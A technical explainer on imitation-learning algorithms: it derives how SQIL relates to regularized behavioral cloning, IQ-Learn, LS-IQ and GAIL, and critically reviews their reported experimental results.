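Other choices of λ_demo change the problem as well as its scale. With λ_demo = 0.05, the target on demonstrated steps is 10, and rescaling the loss cannot change that target to 1. But a reward of 10 at temperature 1 gives the same policy as a reward of 1 at temperature 0.1. A weaker penalty therefore corresponds to a larger reward or a lower temperature, and so to a less random policy. Setting SQIL's reward to 1 fixes the relative strength of cloning and regularization.

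Another mismatch is that SQIL's algorithm averages the squared soft Bellman errors over each data set, while the derivation sums them. With sums, the agent's growing set of transitions would eventually outweigh the demonstrations. SQIL prevents this by using balanced batches.

If the BC loss is a sum over demonstrated steps but the penalty is an average over all N transitions, then λ_demo equals λ/N and the target becomes N/(2λ), so the reward for imitating the expert would grow with every transition the agent recorded. Reddy and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this, and using sums for both terms or averages for both avoids it. But SQIL's fixed label and half-and-half batches are still design decisions that do not follow from the derivation.

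### What the missing initial value does

A one-step problem shows the effect of the V(s_0) term without these complications. Each episode has a single state and two actions, a and b, and ends after either action. The expert chooses a. The next state always has a value of zero, so the implied reward is the Q-value, and neither the discount factor nor the treatment of the target matters. The calculations below use λ_demo = 0.5 and are not in the papers.

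Suppose first that the learner has only the demonstration. SQIL's loss is proportional to (Q(a) − 1)², which is minimized at Q(a) = 1 and doesn't constrain Q(b), so SQIL learns nothing about which action to prefer. If the network gives b a value of 5, the agent picks the wrong action 98 percent of the time at zero loss. RBC adds V(s_0), which grows with Q(b), so minimizing its loss pushes Q(b) down without limit and the policy approaches the expert's.

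The same is true of longer demonstrations if the learner can set each Q-value separately and the expert never repeats a state. SQIL can then set the Q-values of the demonstrated actions, working backward from the last step, so that each implied reward equals 1 whatever values the other actions have. When SQIL trains on expert data alone, a preference for the expert's actions can only come from how the network generalizes.

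Now add one transition in which the agent tried b, with the same weight as the demonstration. SQIL sets Q(a) to 1 and Q(b) to 0, and chooses a 73 percent of the time. RBC minimizes

0.5 Q(a)² + 0.5 Q(b)² − Q(a) + V(s_0)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives Q(a) = π(b) and Q(b) = −π(b), so Q(a) ≈ 0.34 and Q(b) ≈ −0.34. RBC therefore chooses a only 66 percent of the time. With the agent's experience available, the order reverses and SQIL follows the expert more closely than RBC does.

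| Data | SQIL: probability of a | RBC: probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a only | Undetermined | Approaches 100% |
| Demonstration of a, agent's trial of b | 73% | 66% |

The second row agrees with Reddy and colleagues' explanation of why SQIL did better than RBC in one of their tests. They suggest that removing the initial-value term allows higher Q-values and a less random policy, and that tuning RBC's temperature might have the same effect. Adding the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so higher Q-values alone don't make it less random. In this example, SQIL's Q-values are higher by 0.66 for a but only by 0.34 for b, and this difference makes the policy less random.

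The comparison also assumes that both learners have the same data, but in practice each collects transitions with its own policy. If their policies differ early on, their replay buffers will differ too, and the two methods can diverge more than they would from the extra term alone.

### Which statement is exact?

Later descriptions often drop these qualifications. DI-engine's documentation calls SQIL "equivalent" to BC with a regularizer that includes the dynamics, although it later mentions the extra term for the initial state. *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024), which builds on SQIL, presents the RBC loss as the one SQIL uses.

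*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to fine-tuning language models, presents a method that minimizes the RBC loss itself, using only expert data. The loss is −log π plus λ times the square of V + log π − γE[V(s′)]. Since V + log π equals Q, the quantity being squared is the implied reward. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the cloning term, −log π, and so recovers ordinary BC. SQIL doesn't reduce to BC when its own λ is 0, because that only removes the agent's transitions and leaves the squared error on the demonstrations.

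On a fixed set of transitions, SQIL's loss equals the regularized behavioral cloning (RBC) loss minus the soft value of each demonstration's initial state, up to an additive constant and a scale factor. This is exact if the weights match, γ is 1, every demonstration ends in a state of fixed value, and the learner also differentiates through the next state's value. With γ below 1, it remains exact if both losses weight step t of each demonstration by γ^t.

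## Is SQIL a special case of inverse soft-Q learning?

The objective of inverse soft-Q learning also includes the initial state's value, which SQIL leaves out of the RBC loss. SQIL is not a special case of IQ-Learn, the main inverse soft-Q method, in the form Garg and colleagues derived. It is much closer to the version they ran on continuous control tasks, which also penalizes the implied rewards of the agent's transitions. In a task that never ends, that version and SQIL fit the implied reward to labels that differ only by a constant.

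### The IQ-Learn objective

In the maximum entropy form of inverse reinforcement learning that Ho and Ermon used, a reward r competes with a policy π:

max over r, min over π of E_expert[r] − E_agent[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

E_expert and E_agent are averages over the occupancies of the expert and of π, and H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy. The penalty ψ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Garg and colleagues replace GAIL's two competing networks with a single function in three steps.

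1. Replace the reward with the implied reward r_Q of a soft Q-function. This loses nothing, since each Q corresponds to exactly one reward.
2. Use the soft policy, π ∝ exp Q, which is the best response to r_Q.
3. Simplify the agent's terms. For the soft policy, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) equals V(s), so reward plus entropy comes to V(s) − γV(s′) at each step. With step t weighted by γ^t, all the values after the first cancel, leaving (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)].

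The learner then maximizes

J(Q) = E_expert[r_Q] − (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] − ψ(r_Q).

Apart from the factor 1 − γ, E[V(s_0)] is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy could collect under r_Q. IQ-Learn therefore looks for a Q whose implied reward brings the expert's score as close as possible to that maximum while keeping the penalty small. For finitely many states and actions, the problem has a single solution, and the Q-function that solves it gives both the reward and the policy.

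### Without a penalty, IQ-Learn is behavioral cloning

The cancellation in step 3 works for any policy's occupancy, because V depends only on the state. It therefore works for the expert's:

E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)] = (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)]

Setting ψ to 0 and substituting this into J gives

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)].

Since Q − V is log π, this is the negative of the BC loss, averaged over the expert's occupancy. In the cart example, the Q-values from BC give the demonstrated step an implied reward of 0.256, and (1 − γ)V(s_0) is 0.305. The difference is −0.049, which, as expected, is the log of the 95 percent probability that the cart steers left.

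The next state's value no longer appears. With exact expectations, inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted reward therefore has no advantage over behavioral cloning, and any information about which states actions lead to must come from the penalty.

In practice, Garg and colleagues found that estimating V(s_0) from initial states alone led to overfitting to those states. When the learner can act in the environment, they instead average V(s) − γV(s′) over a batch drawn half from the agent's replay buffer and half from the demonstrations. The cancellation requires weights of γ^t, but a replay buffer samples early and late steps equally. Over a long run, the estimate is therefore close to (1 − γ) times the average value of all the states in the batch. As Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ*, this treats every state the agent visits as an initial state. Even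 without a penalty, the practical algorithm would then push down values in states that BC ignores.

### Penalizing the expert's rewards

The penalty that Garg and colleagues use most is the squared implied reward on the expert's transitions, ψ = c E_expert[r_Q²]. Completing the square, as in the derivation of SQIL from RBC, turns the maximization of J into the minimization of

c E_expert[(r_Q − 1/(2c))²] + (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)].

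The expert's transitions get a constant target reward, which is 1 when c = 0.5. This matches the first half of SQIL's loss, but the second half, which pulls the agent's implied rewards towards 0, is missing. Only the downward push on V(s_0) limits those rewards. The result is the RBC loss with discounted weights and no penalty on the agent's transitions.

The push on V(s_0) also means that the expert's implied rewards generally don't reach their target. If the agent's policy is held fixed, the best reward for a state-action pair is

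r(s,a) = (1 − ρ_agent/ρ_E) / (2c),

where ρ_E and ρ_agent are the two occupancies of the pair. When the agent matches the expert, this is 0. A pair that the agent visits ten times as often as the expert gets −9 at c = 0.5, and the reward for a pair that the expert never visits has no lower limit.

Substituting this reward into the objective gives the quantity that the policy has to minimize, apart from the entropy term:

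(1/(4c)) Σ (ρ_agent − ρ_E)² / ρ_E

The sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is infinite if the agent does anything the expert never does, as almost every learner does at first.

That may be why the expert-only penalty was unstable in practice. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues also penalized the agent's implied rewards, which they say made the Q-values more stable. Their derivation doesn't cover this change.

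### Penalizing both gives two fixed rewards

The analysis by Al-Hafez and colleagues starts from this change. They use the mixture regularizer

ψ = c (α E_expert[r_Q²] + (1 − α) E_agent[r_Q²]),

where c is the strength of the penalty. Here α is the expert's share of it, usually 0.5, and no longer the temperature, which stays at 1. This time the agent's average reward stays in the objective as −E_agent[r_Q] instead of becoming −(1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] and an entropy term. Each data set then has a linear term and a squared term.

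For the expert, completing the square gives

r_Q − αc r_Q² = −αc (r_Q − 1/(2αc))² + constant.

For the agent, the linear term has the opposite sign:

−r_Q − (1 − α)c r_Q² = −(1 − α)c (r_Q + 1/(2(1 − α)c))² + constant.

Dividing by c and changing the sign gives their Proposition 3.1. Maximizing the regularized objective is the same as minimizing

α E_expert[(r_Q − r_max)²] + (1 − α) E_agent[(r_Q − r_min)²] + (β/c) H(π)

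with r_max = 1/(2αc) and r_min = −1/(2(1 − α)c), where β is the weight on entropy.

Each squared term is a squared soft Bellman error with a fixed reward. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, the rewards are 1 for the expert and −1 for the agent. The entropy term does not affect an update to Q that holds the policy fixed. The inverse reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is unknown, has become a reinforcement learning problem with two known rewards. The strength c sets the size of those rewards and therefore the scale of Q.

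As α approaches 1, the agent's squared term gets less weight and its target goes to minus infinity. In the limit, only a linear term that pushes the agent's rewards down remains. This is equivalent to pushing down V(s_0), so the expert-only objective is the limiting case of the mixture.

The mixture also fixes the problem of unlimited rewards. With α = 0.5, the best reward for a fixed policy is

r(s,a) = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_agent) / (ρ_E + ρ_agent),

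which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. The divergence that the policy minimizes is

(1/(2c)) Σ (ρ_E − ρ_agent)² / (ρ_E + ρ_agent).

This is a chi-squared divergence between the expert's occupancy and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's. It is 0 when the expert's and agent's occupancies are the same, and reaches its maximum of 1/c when they have no state-action pairs in common.

The cart that steers left 90% of the time in the lane and 50% of the time on the verge has an occupancy of about 0.23 outside the demonstrated pair. Its divergence from the expert is infinite with the expert-only penalty, but about 0.26 out of a possible 2 with the mixture penalty and c = 0.5. In the mixture case, the best rewards are 0.26 for steering left in the lane and −2 for everything else.

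### From LS-IQ's labels to SQIL's

Al-Hafez and colleagues note the close relation to SQIL, but add that its reward of 0 for the agent is "infeasible" in their setting when α is below 1. This is correct under the formula, because the agent's label, −1/(2(1 − α)c), is negative for every finite c. It approaches 0 only as c grows without limit, and the expert's label then approaches 0 too.

But the policy depends on the labels less directly than this suggests. If c = 1/(2α(1 − α)), the expert's label is 1 − α and the agent's is −α. Adding α to both gives SQIL's labels, 1 and 0.

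In a task that never ends, adding α to every reward does not change the policy. If every Q rises by α/(1 − γ), every V rises by the same amount, so the implied reward, Q − γV(s′), rises by α/(1 − γ) − γα/(1 − γ) = α. The labels also rise by α, so each squared error stays the same. The policy stays the same too, because it depends only on Q − V. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, SQIL's Q-values are 5 higher than those for labels of 0.5 and −0.5.

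The weights also match, with λ in SQIL equal to (1 − α)/α in the mixture. Both are the weight on the agent's squared error relative to the expert's. SQIL's default of λ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5 and c = 2. The λ of 0.01 used for the car-racing game corresponds to α ≈ 0.99 and c ≈ 51, with labels of about 0.01 for the expert and −0.99 for the agent before the shift.

Other values of c change the gap between the labels, which is 1/(2α(1 − α)c). With α = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the gap is 4. The corresponding version of SQIL would give demonstrations a reward of 4, or a reward of 1 with a temperature of 0.25.

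Al-Hafez and colleagues do not make this shift argument. It fails when episodes can end, because a longer episode collects the added constant more times.

The argument also shows what SQIL loses by dropping V(s_0) from the RBC loss. Suppose the agent's data always come from its current policy, step t has weight γ^t, and both penalty weights are 0.5. Since (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] equals E_agent[r_Q] plus entropy, RBC is then the mixture objective with c = 1 and α = 0.5, and its labels are 1 for the expert and −1 for the agent. Dropping V(s_0) changes the agent's label to 0. This halves the gap between the labels, which is equivalent to doubling the temperature in a never-ending task.

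In the one-step problem where the expert chooses a over b, if the agent's data follow its current policy, which chooses a with probability p, SQIL's effective reward is 1/(1 + p) for a and 0 for b. The soft policy is consistent with these rewards at p ≈ 0.65. With RBC, the gap between a and b is twice as large for the same p, and p settles at about 0.76.

The earlier comparison gave the opposite result. There, the agent's only transition was one trial of b, and SQIL chose a more often than RBC did (73 percent against 66). So whether dropping V(s_0) makes the policy more or less random depends on what is in the replay buffer. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the penalty on V(s_0) made RBC perform worse than SQIL, but the penalty does not always make the policy more random.

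### SQIL's hidden discriminator

With equal numbers of expert and agent examples, the best possible discriminator estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert as

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_agent).

This is SQIL's effective reward at λ = 1 if the sampling frequencies match the occupancies. It also equals 0.5 plus the best reward under the mixture regularizer at c = 2. SQIL has no separate discriminator, but fitting Q to labels of 1 and 0 produces the same ratio in the implied reward. As before, this is exact only if the learner can set each Q-value separately.

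Al-Hafez and colleagues similarly compare their loss with that of the discriminator in a least-squares generative adversarial network, which fits numerical labels by minimizing squared error. With α = 0.5 and c = 1, the two losses differ only in the entropy term.

GAIL usually rewards the policy with a function of D rather than D itself. In one version Reddy and colleagues tested on Atari games, the reward was −log(1 − D). The table compares the rewards each method would give for a fixed agent, with λ = 1 for SQIL, c = 2 and α = 0.5 for the mixture, and c = 0.5 for expert-only IQ-Learn.

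| How often the agent visits the pair, relative to the expert | D, and SQIL's effective reward | Mixture | Expert-only IQ-Learn | GAIL, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No upper limit |
| Half as often | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Three times as often | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2 | 0.29 |
| Only the agent visits it | 0 | −0.5 | No lower limit | 0 |

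All four rewards fall as the agent overuses a state-action pair, so they discourage it from repeating one demonstrated pair at the expense of the others. They differ mainly at the extremes. GAIL's reward has no upper bound for pairs the agent neglects, and expert-only IQ-Learn's reward has no lower bound for pairs the expert never uses. The SQIL and mixture rewards are bounded above and below.

SQIL does not train a second network, but its effective reward still changes with the agent's behavior, as a discriminator's output would.

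### What still separates the methods

**The penalty depends on the policy.** Step 2 of the IQ-Learn derivation takes the soft policy as the best response to r_Q. The soft policy is no longer the best response if the penalty includes the agent's transitions, because the policy then affects the penalty. The best response instead maximizes the average of r + c(1 − α)r², plus entropy. Al-Hafez and colleagues use a network, which they call a regularization critic, to estimate the discounted sum of future squared rewards, and add its output, multiplied by c(1 − α), to the value of each action.

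At c = 2 and α = 0.5, the corrected reward is r + r² = (r + 0.5)² − 0.25, a simple form that the paper does not give. Since r + 0.5 is SQIL's effective reward, the policy must maximize the square of that reward, apart from a constant. A pair that the agent visits as often as the expert would count for 0.25 instead of 0.5, while a demonstrated pair that the agent never tries would still count for 1.

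In the one-step problem, this correction lowers the probability of a from 65 to 60 percent. SQIL and the uncorrected mixture give the same result here, but neither solves the original inverse reinforcement learning problem. The difference may matter little on larger tasks. In an ablation with ten random seeds, Al-Hafez and colleagues found that their additional critics had little effect.

In the theory, E_agent is an average over the current policy's occupancy, but SQIL's buffer also holds transitions from earlier policies. Suppose half of the agent's data come from an early policy that never took a certain demonstrated step, and the other half from a policy that matches the expert. The effective reward for that step is then 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, instead of the 0.5 it would be if all the data came from the matching policy.

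SQIL departs from the theory by drawing the agent's transitions from stored data, but the practical versions of IQ-Learn and LS-IQ do too. In this respect, all three algorithms approximate the same objective.

Proposition 3.1 averages over next states before squaring the error, while SQIL squares the error for each individual observed transition. If SQIL also differentiates through the next state's value, its loss gains a penalty on variable outcomes that is present in RBC but not in the proposition.

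Many implementations avoid the extra penalty by holding the next state's value fixed during each update, but then they no longer follow the gradient of the IQ-Learn objective. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this choice by arguing that once the objective looks like reinforcement learning with fixed rewards, it makes sense to use the usual stabilizing tools. These include a target network, a slowly updated copy of the Q-network that supplies the next state's value.

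Rewards recovered from the trained networks also suggest that the methods differ in practice. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Garg and colleagues compared the total reward each method assigned to an episode with the true total. The correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. This is only one task, and it does not test the shift argument because Hopper episodes can end early. But the result is a reason not to treat SQIL's implied reward as interchangeable with IQ-Learn's.

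### How accurate are other "special case" claims?

Garg and colleagues say that SQIL simplifies the inverse reinforcement learning problem by fixing the reward, but they do not describe it as a special case of IQ-Learn. They do, however, write that IQ-Learn recovers RCAL, the regularized behavioral cloning of Piot and co-authors, as a special case. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because RCAL uses a hard maximum, a margin and the absolute value of the implied reward, and it also penalizes transitions from other policies.

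If RCAL used the soft value, dropped the margin and penalized only the expert's transitions, its loss would be the IQ-Learn objective with ψ = λ E_expert[|r_Q|], which belongs to the family of penalties that Garg and colleagues allow. Later in their paper, they say more carefully that the offline version of their squared-penalty objective "shares similarities" with regularized behavioral cloning, and they note that this simplification does not apply when the learner acts in the environment.

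A different family tree comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*. In their framework, a moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions. If the agent matches the expert on every function in a class that includes the true reward, it must earn as much as the expert. They describe learning as a game in which a discriminator picks the function f on which the two differ most, and the agent changes its policy to reduce the difference:

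U(π, f) = (1/T) (E_π[Σ f(s_t,a_t)] − E_expert[Σ f(s_t,a_t)])

Here T is the length of an episode, and the averages are over whole trajectories. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the policy is within ε of an equilibrium of this game, its total reward is at most 2εT below the expert's. For methods that match action values only on the expert's states, including BC, the corresponding bound is 2εT².

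Swamy and colleagues write that GAIL and SQIL "can be understood as also solving this or a related game", and they classify SQIL as a reward-matching method. Whether SQIL solves this game or a related one matters because the linear bound applies only to policies near an equilibrium, and the paper's main text does not show that SQIL reaches one. Al-Hafez and colleagues later cite the paper as explicitly showing that SQIL is a moment-matching algorithm, which is a stronger claim than the quoted remark.

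Swamy and colleagues are more specific when they compare SQIL with their own method, AdRIL, which alternates between maximum entropy reinforcement learning and updating the discriminator with a formula. In AdRIL's simplest form, if no state occurs twice, the reward in round k is 1 on the expert's data, a negative number proportional to 1/k on earlier rollouts that differ from the expert's, and 0 elsewhere. They call SQIL a "degenerate case" of AdRIL that never updates the discriminator, and say it therefore loses the guarantees on solution quality. So even by their account, the classification does not give SQIL the linear bound.

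SQIL's labels match AdRIL's reward before the agent has any rollouts, which is 1 on the expert's data and 0 elsewhere. The comparison is weaker when the agent repeats the expert's state-action pairs. In the cart example, AdRIL's initial reward function, if frozen, would give the agent 1 every time it steered left in the lane. SQIL labels those transitions 0, so the discriminator implicit in its regression changes even though the labels are fixed, and the effective reward falls to 0.5 as the agent improves.

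The table below gives each method's loss in terms of the same implied reward. The RBC row weights the two data sets separately, and its labels are those that remain after completing the square with discounted weights. The LS-IQ row gives the loss in Proposition 3.1. The algorithm Al-Hafez and colleagues recommend goes further and fits the expert's Q-values directly to the constant r_max/(1 − γ).

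| Method | Loss to minimize | Expert's label | Agent's label | Separate push on values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | −E_expert[Q − V] | None | None | All demonstrated states |
| RBC | −E_expert[Q − V] + λ_demo E_expert[r_Q²] + λ_samp E_agent[r_Q²] | 1/(2λ_demo) | 0 | Initial state |
| IQ-Learn, expert-only squared penalty | −E_expert[r_Q] + c E_expert[r_Q²] + (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)] | 1/(2c) | None | Initial state |
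| LS-IQ, mixture regularizer | α E_expert[(r_Q − r_max)²] + (1 − α) E_agent[(r_Q − r_min)²] + (β/c)H(π) | r_max = 1/(2αc) | r_min = −1/(2(1 − α)c) | None |
| SQIL | E_expert[(r_Q − 1)²] + λ E_agent[r_Q²] | 1 | 0 | None |

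## How well has SQIL performed in experiments?

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on seven simulated tasks, four of them with images as input. It clearly beat behavioral cloning (BC) when the agent started somewhere the demonstrations did not cover, but it offered little improvement where BC already did well. Later papers have mostly used SQIL as a baseline, and their methods usually beat it.

### Car Racing

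In Car Racing, the agent sees images of a track and earns points for driving along it. The 20 demonstrations came from a publicly available pre-trained policy, and all began with the car parallel to the track. In the harder condition, the car started at 90 degrees to the track, so the agent had to make a tight turn that was not in the demonstrations before it could imitate the expert.

| Method | Car turned 90 degrees | Normal start |
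|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −21 ± 56 | −68 ± 4 |
| BC | −45 ± 18 | 698 ± 10 |
| GAIL | −97 ± 3 | −66 ± 8 |
| SQIL | 375 ± 19 | 704 ± 6 |
| Expert | 480 ± 11 | 704 ± 79 |

The scores are averages over 100 episodes after training, with standard errors over three random seeds. From the normal start, BC almost matches the expert, so SQIL has little room to improve on it. When the car starts out turned, BC tends to drive straight ahead into the grass and does no better than random actions. SQIL learns to turn through the grass, straighten up and follow the track, and its score is about four fifths of the way from random to expert.

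SQIL practiced from the turned position throughout training, while BC cannot practice at all. The experiment shows that SQIL can learn a recovery by trial and error without seeing the task's reward. Reddy and colleagues describe this as generalizing to a new starting position, but the result does not show that a trained SQIL agent would cope with a start it had never seen.

The comparison with GAIL is less informative because GAIL learned almost nothing. It stayed near the random score even from the normal start, where plain cloning was enough, so its failure has little to do with the turn. SQIL and GAIL both used deep Q-learning here and differed mainly in their rewards. The researchers conclude that GAIL struggled to train a discriminator on images. SQIL has an advantage here because it doesn't need a discriminator.

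### Atari and simulated bodies

On the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, each agent had 20 demonstrations. SQIL outperformed BC and GAIL on all three games, although a GAIL variant that treats the end of an episode differently did better than SQIL on Breakout.

The tests on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, used the soft actor-critic version of SQIL. It beat BC on both and performed about as well as GAIL. This comparison is less controlled than the others because Reddy and colleagues took the BC and GAIL scores from results OpenAI published with its Baselines library in 2017, and scored SQIL on its best 10 consecutive training episodes. GAIL also had an advantage on HalfCheetah because it started from a policy pre-trained with BC.

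### The Lunar Lander ablation

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a craft's engines to land it on a pad. Reddy and colleagues used this game to test which parts of SQIL matter by removing or replacing one at a time. They collected 100 demonstrations, and in the harder condition the agent started from a position that appears in none of them. The score is the share of successful landings in the best 100 consecutive episodes of training, averaged over five seeds.

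| Method | Shifted start | Normal start |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL without agent samples (λ = 0) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL with samples from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Regularized behavioral cloning (RBC) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Every method lands at least 82 percent of the time from the normal start, so only the results from the shifted start distinguish them. Most of those results have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, which are small compared with the gaps between SQIL and its variants.

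Without the agent's own transitions, success falls to about the level of random actions (0.10). This agrees with the one-step example, in which demonstrations alone left the values of other actions undetermined. From the normal start, however, the same variant lands 87 percent of the time, apparently because the network generalizes well enough from the demonstrated actions to assign them higher values than the others.

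The size of this effect is surprising because the full method gave the agent's transitions a weight (λ) of only 0.000001 in this game, yet including them makes the difference between 0.12 and 0.89. This would be expected with a table of Q-values, where even a tiny weight on the agent's transitions determines the values that the demonstrations don't. It is harder to explain with a neural network and limited training time. One possible explanation, which the ablation does not test, is that the Adam optimizer scales its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so a weak signal can still change the network once the errors on the demonstrations are small.

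Garg and colleagues later ran a similar test with IQ-Learn, starting the lander near the top left corner of the screen instead of the top center. When IQ-Learn was trained only on recorded data, the lander tended to fly out of view. When it could practice, it learned to move sideways to the center and then land as the expert did, earning an average reward of 250 with 10 demonstrations. As in continuous control, it helped to penalize the agent's implied rewards too. Garg and colleagues give no SQIL score for this test.

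Setting γ = 0 removes look-ahead, because the next state's value disappears from the loss. The network learns to output 1 for the expert's state-action pairs and 0 for the agent's, so it acts as a kind of classifier for expert-like actions. This version does much better than BC (0.41 against 0.07), so recognizing such actions helps on its own, but more than half of SQIL's success depends on the value of later states.

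**Random samples.** This variant also trains on the outcomes of actions, but its extra transitions come from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. A craft flown this way will rarely come near a controlled landing, so the learner gets little data on the states it later reaches. The success rate drops to 0.47. The agent needs data from its own attempts as well as general information about the dynamics.

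The study did not vary the labels or the half-and-half batches, so the ablation cannot show how much either of them contributes.

### Why did RBC do worse?

Under ideal conditions, the RBC loss differs from SQIL's only by the soft value of the initial state, V(s_0). Reddy and colleagues expected the two methods to perform comparably, but RBC landed 66 percent of the time from the shifted start, compared with 89 percent for SQIL. They suggest that the penalty on V(s_0) caused the difference.

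The penalty may do harm because it applies at the wrong starting state, though this is an untested inference. RBC takes V(s_0) from the start of the demonstrations. If the agent also starts there, the penalty acts like a label of −1 on the agent's transitions, given matching weights and up-to-date data. If the agent starts elsewhere, this no longer holds, and RBC lowers the value of a state the agent is trying to return to without making its other options correspondingly worse.

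A small extension of the one-step problem shows the effect. The expert starts in s_0, where either action ends the episode, and chooses a over b. The agent starts in a different state, where one action leads to s_0 and the other ends the episode. Suppose γ = 1, both penalty weights in RBC are 0.5, and the agent's data come from its current policy, with one agent episode per demonstration. The soft policies consistent with their own data are then as follows.

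| Method | Agent goes to s_0 | Agent then chooses a |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 75% | 66% |
| RBC | 56% | 87% |

RBC imitates the expert more accurately than SQIL once it reaches s_0, but it goes there less often. In this short problem, the two effects cancel, and both agents complete the expert's behavior a little under half the time. RBC's weaker tendency to return would probably hurt more in a lander that has to make many decisions on the way back. This would fit the ablation, in which RBC matched SQIL from the normal start and did worse only from the shifted one. But the normal start was easy for every method, so it may have hidden a difference between the two.

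The weights could also explain this result. The published RBC loss has a single λ for both data sets, whereas SQIL weighted errors on the agent's data a millionth as heavily as errors on the expert's in this game. Reddy and colleagues split the weight in two for their derivation, but they do not list separate values for the RBC experiment. If RBC ran with equal weights, the ablation changed the balance between the data sets as well as adding V(s_0). The zero labels in RBC would then have reduced the effective reward for imitation as the agent improved, which SQIL's tiny λ almost entirely prevents. Running RBC with SQIL's weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

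### The trouble with scoring the best stretch

The Car Racing scores come from policies tested after training. SQIL's Lunar Lander and MuJoCo scores come from its best stretch during training, which is a more favorable measure.

Scoring a policy by its best stretch of episodes overstates its performance, because the best stretch is partly luck. If a policy always has an 80 percent chance of landing, the best of 50 separate 100-episode blocks will contain about 88 successes on average. Shorter blocks inflate the score more, and the MuJoCo results use only 10 episodes.

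The measure also doesn't reflect later decline, so an agent that reaches 89 percent and then falls to 50 still scores 0.89. This matters especially for SQIL because the effective reward for imitation changes as the agent improves, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the loss has settled. An imitation learner can follow that advice using its own loss, but identifying its best stretch would require the task's score, which is unavailable in this problem setting. A fairer test would have reported the score when the loss settled.

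This rule distorts some comparisons more than others. In Lunar Lander, every method benefited from it, and luck cannot explain the difference between 0.12 and 0.89, so the main findings of the ablation are probably sound. The gap between SQIL's 0.89 and the expert's 0.93 is too small to interpret. In the MuJoCo tests, SQIL's best 10 episodes were compared with published scores for BC and GAIL, so "about as well as GAIL" is a weaker result than it seems.

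Some of the reported uncertainties are also odd. The paper gives 0.89 ± 0.31 for the expert from the normal start in Lunar Lander. The 0.31 is supposedly a standard error over five seeds, but it matches the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail outcome with an 89 percent chance of success. The 0.10 ± 0.30 for random actions from the shifted start has the same pattern. These two uncertainties seem to measure something different from the others in the table.

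### Comparisons from 2021 and 2023

Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with other methods on five MuJoCo tasks, using a single demonstration for each. They write that SQIL was not competitive on these tasks and omit its results, so the size of the gap is unknown. IQ-Learn nearly matched or exceeded the expert on most tasks. On Humanoid, for example, it scored 5,227 points and the expert scored 5,313.

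The IQ-Learn paper compared the two methods on Atari with 20 demonstrations, running SQIL from its original public code. It reports that IQ-Learn reached 3 to 7 times the normalized score of earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. IQ-Learn scored 19 in Pong against the expert's 21, 320 in Breakout against 376, and 807 in Space Invaders against 823. If IQ-Learn was close to 1 on the normalized scale, SQIL must have scored roughly 0.14 to 0.33. The ratio depends on when training stopped, since IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps and slower methods might have caught up later.

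Al-Hafez and colleagues reimplemented SQIL, GAIL, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ in the MushroomRL software library and checked that each performed comparably to its original implementation. They tested five MuJoCo tasks with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations. They also built a new task in which a simulated Atlas humanoid robot must walk at the expert's speed of 1.25 meters per second. The robot's arms are fixed, which leaves 10 joints to control, and the learners had 100 demonstrations. LS-IQ performed at least as well as every baseline, including SQIL. They plotted the SQIL results as curves and did not provide a table of scores.

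This comparison is better controlled than the original MuJoCo tests because all methods share a code base and the main experiments use five seeds at each number of demonstrations. But the tuning was not quite equal. The researchers tuned LS-IQ's penalty strength and entropy weight separately on each task, while for the baselines they used the original authors' settings where those existed and searched for new ones elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues had tested SQIL on only two of the five MuJoCo tasks.

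### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still include SQIL as a baseline. *RIZE* introduces a method that learns the target rewards during training instead of fixing them, and compares it with SQIL, LS-IQ and IQ-Learn on four MuJoCo tasks, with 3 and 10 demonstrations and five seeds. The SQIL runs use the LS-IQ code. The new method beats SQIL on all four tasks and is the only one to reach expert level on Humanoid. The results appear only in plots. One plot shows the top 25 percent of episode returns, which has the same weakness as scoring the best stretch.

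*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) adds SQIL to its baselines on a set of manipulation tasks. Its method generally outperforms all the added baselines, although GAIL does better on the ShelfPlace task. The text does not discuss SQIL's performance separately.

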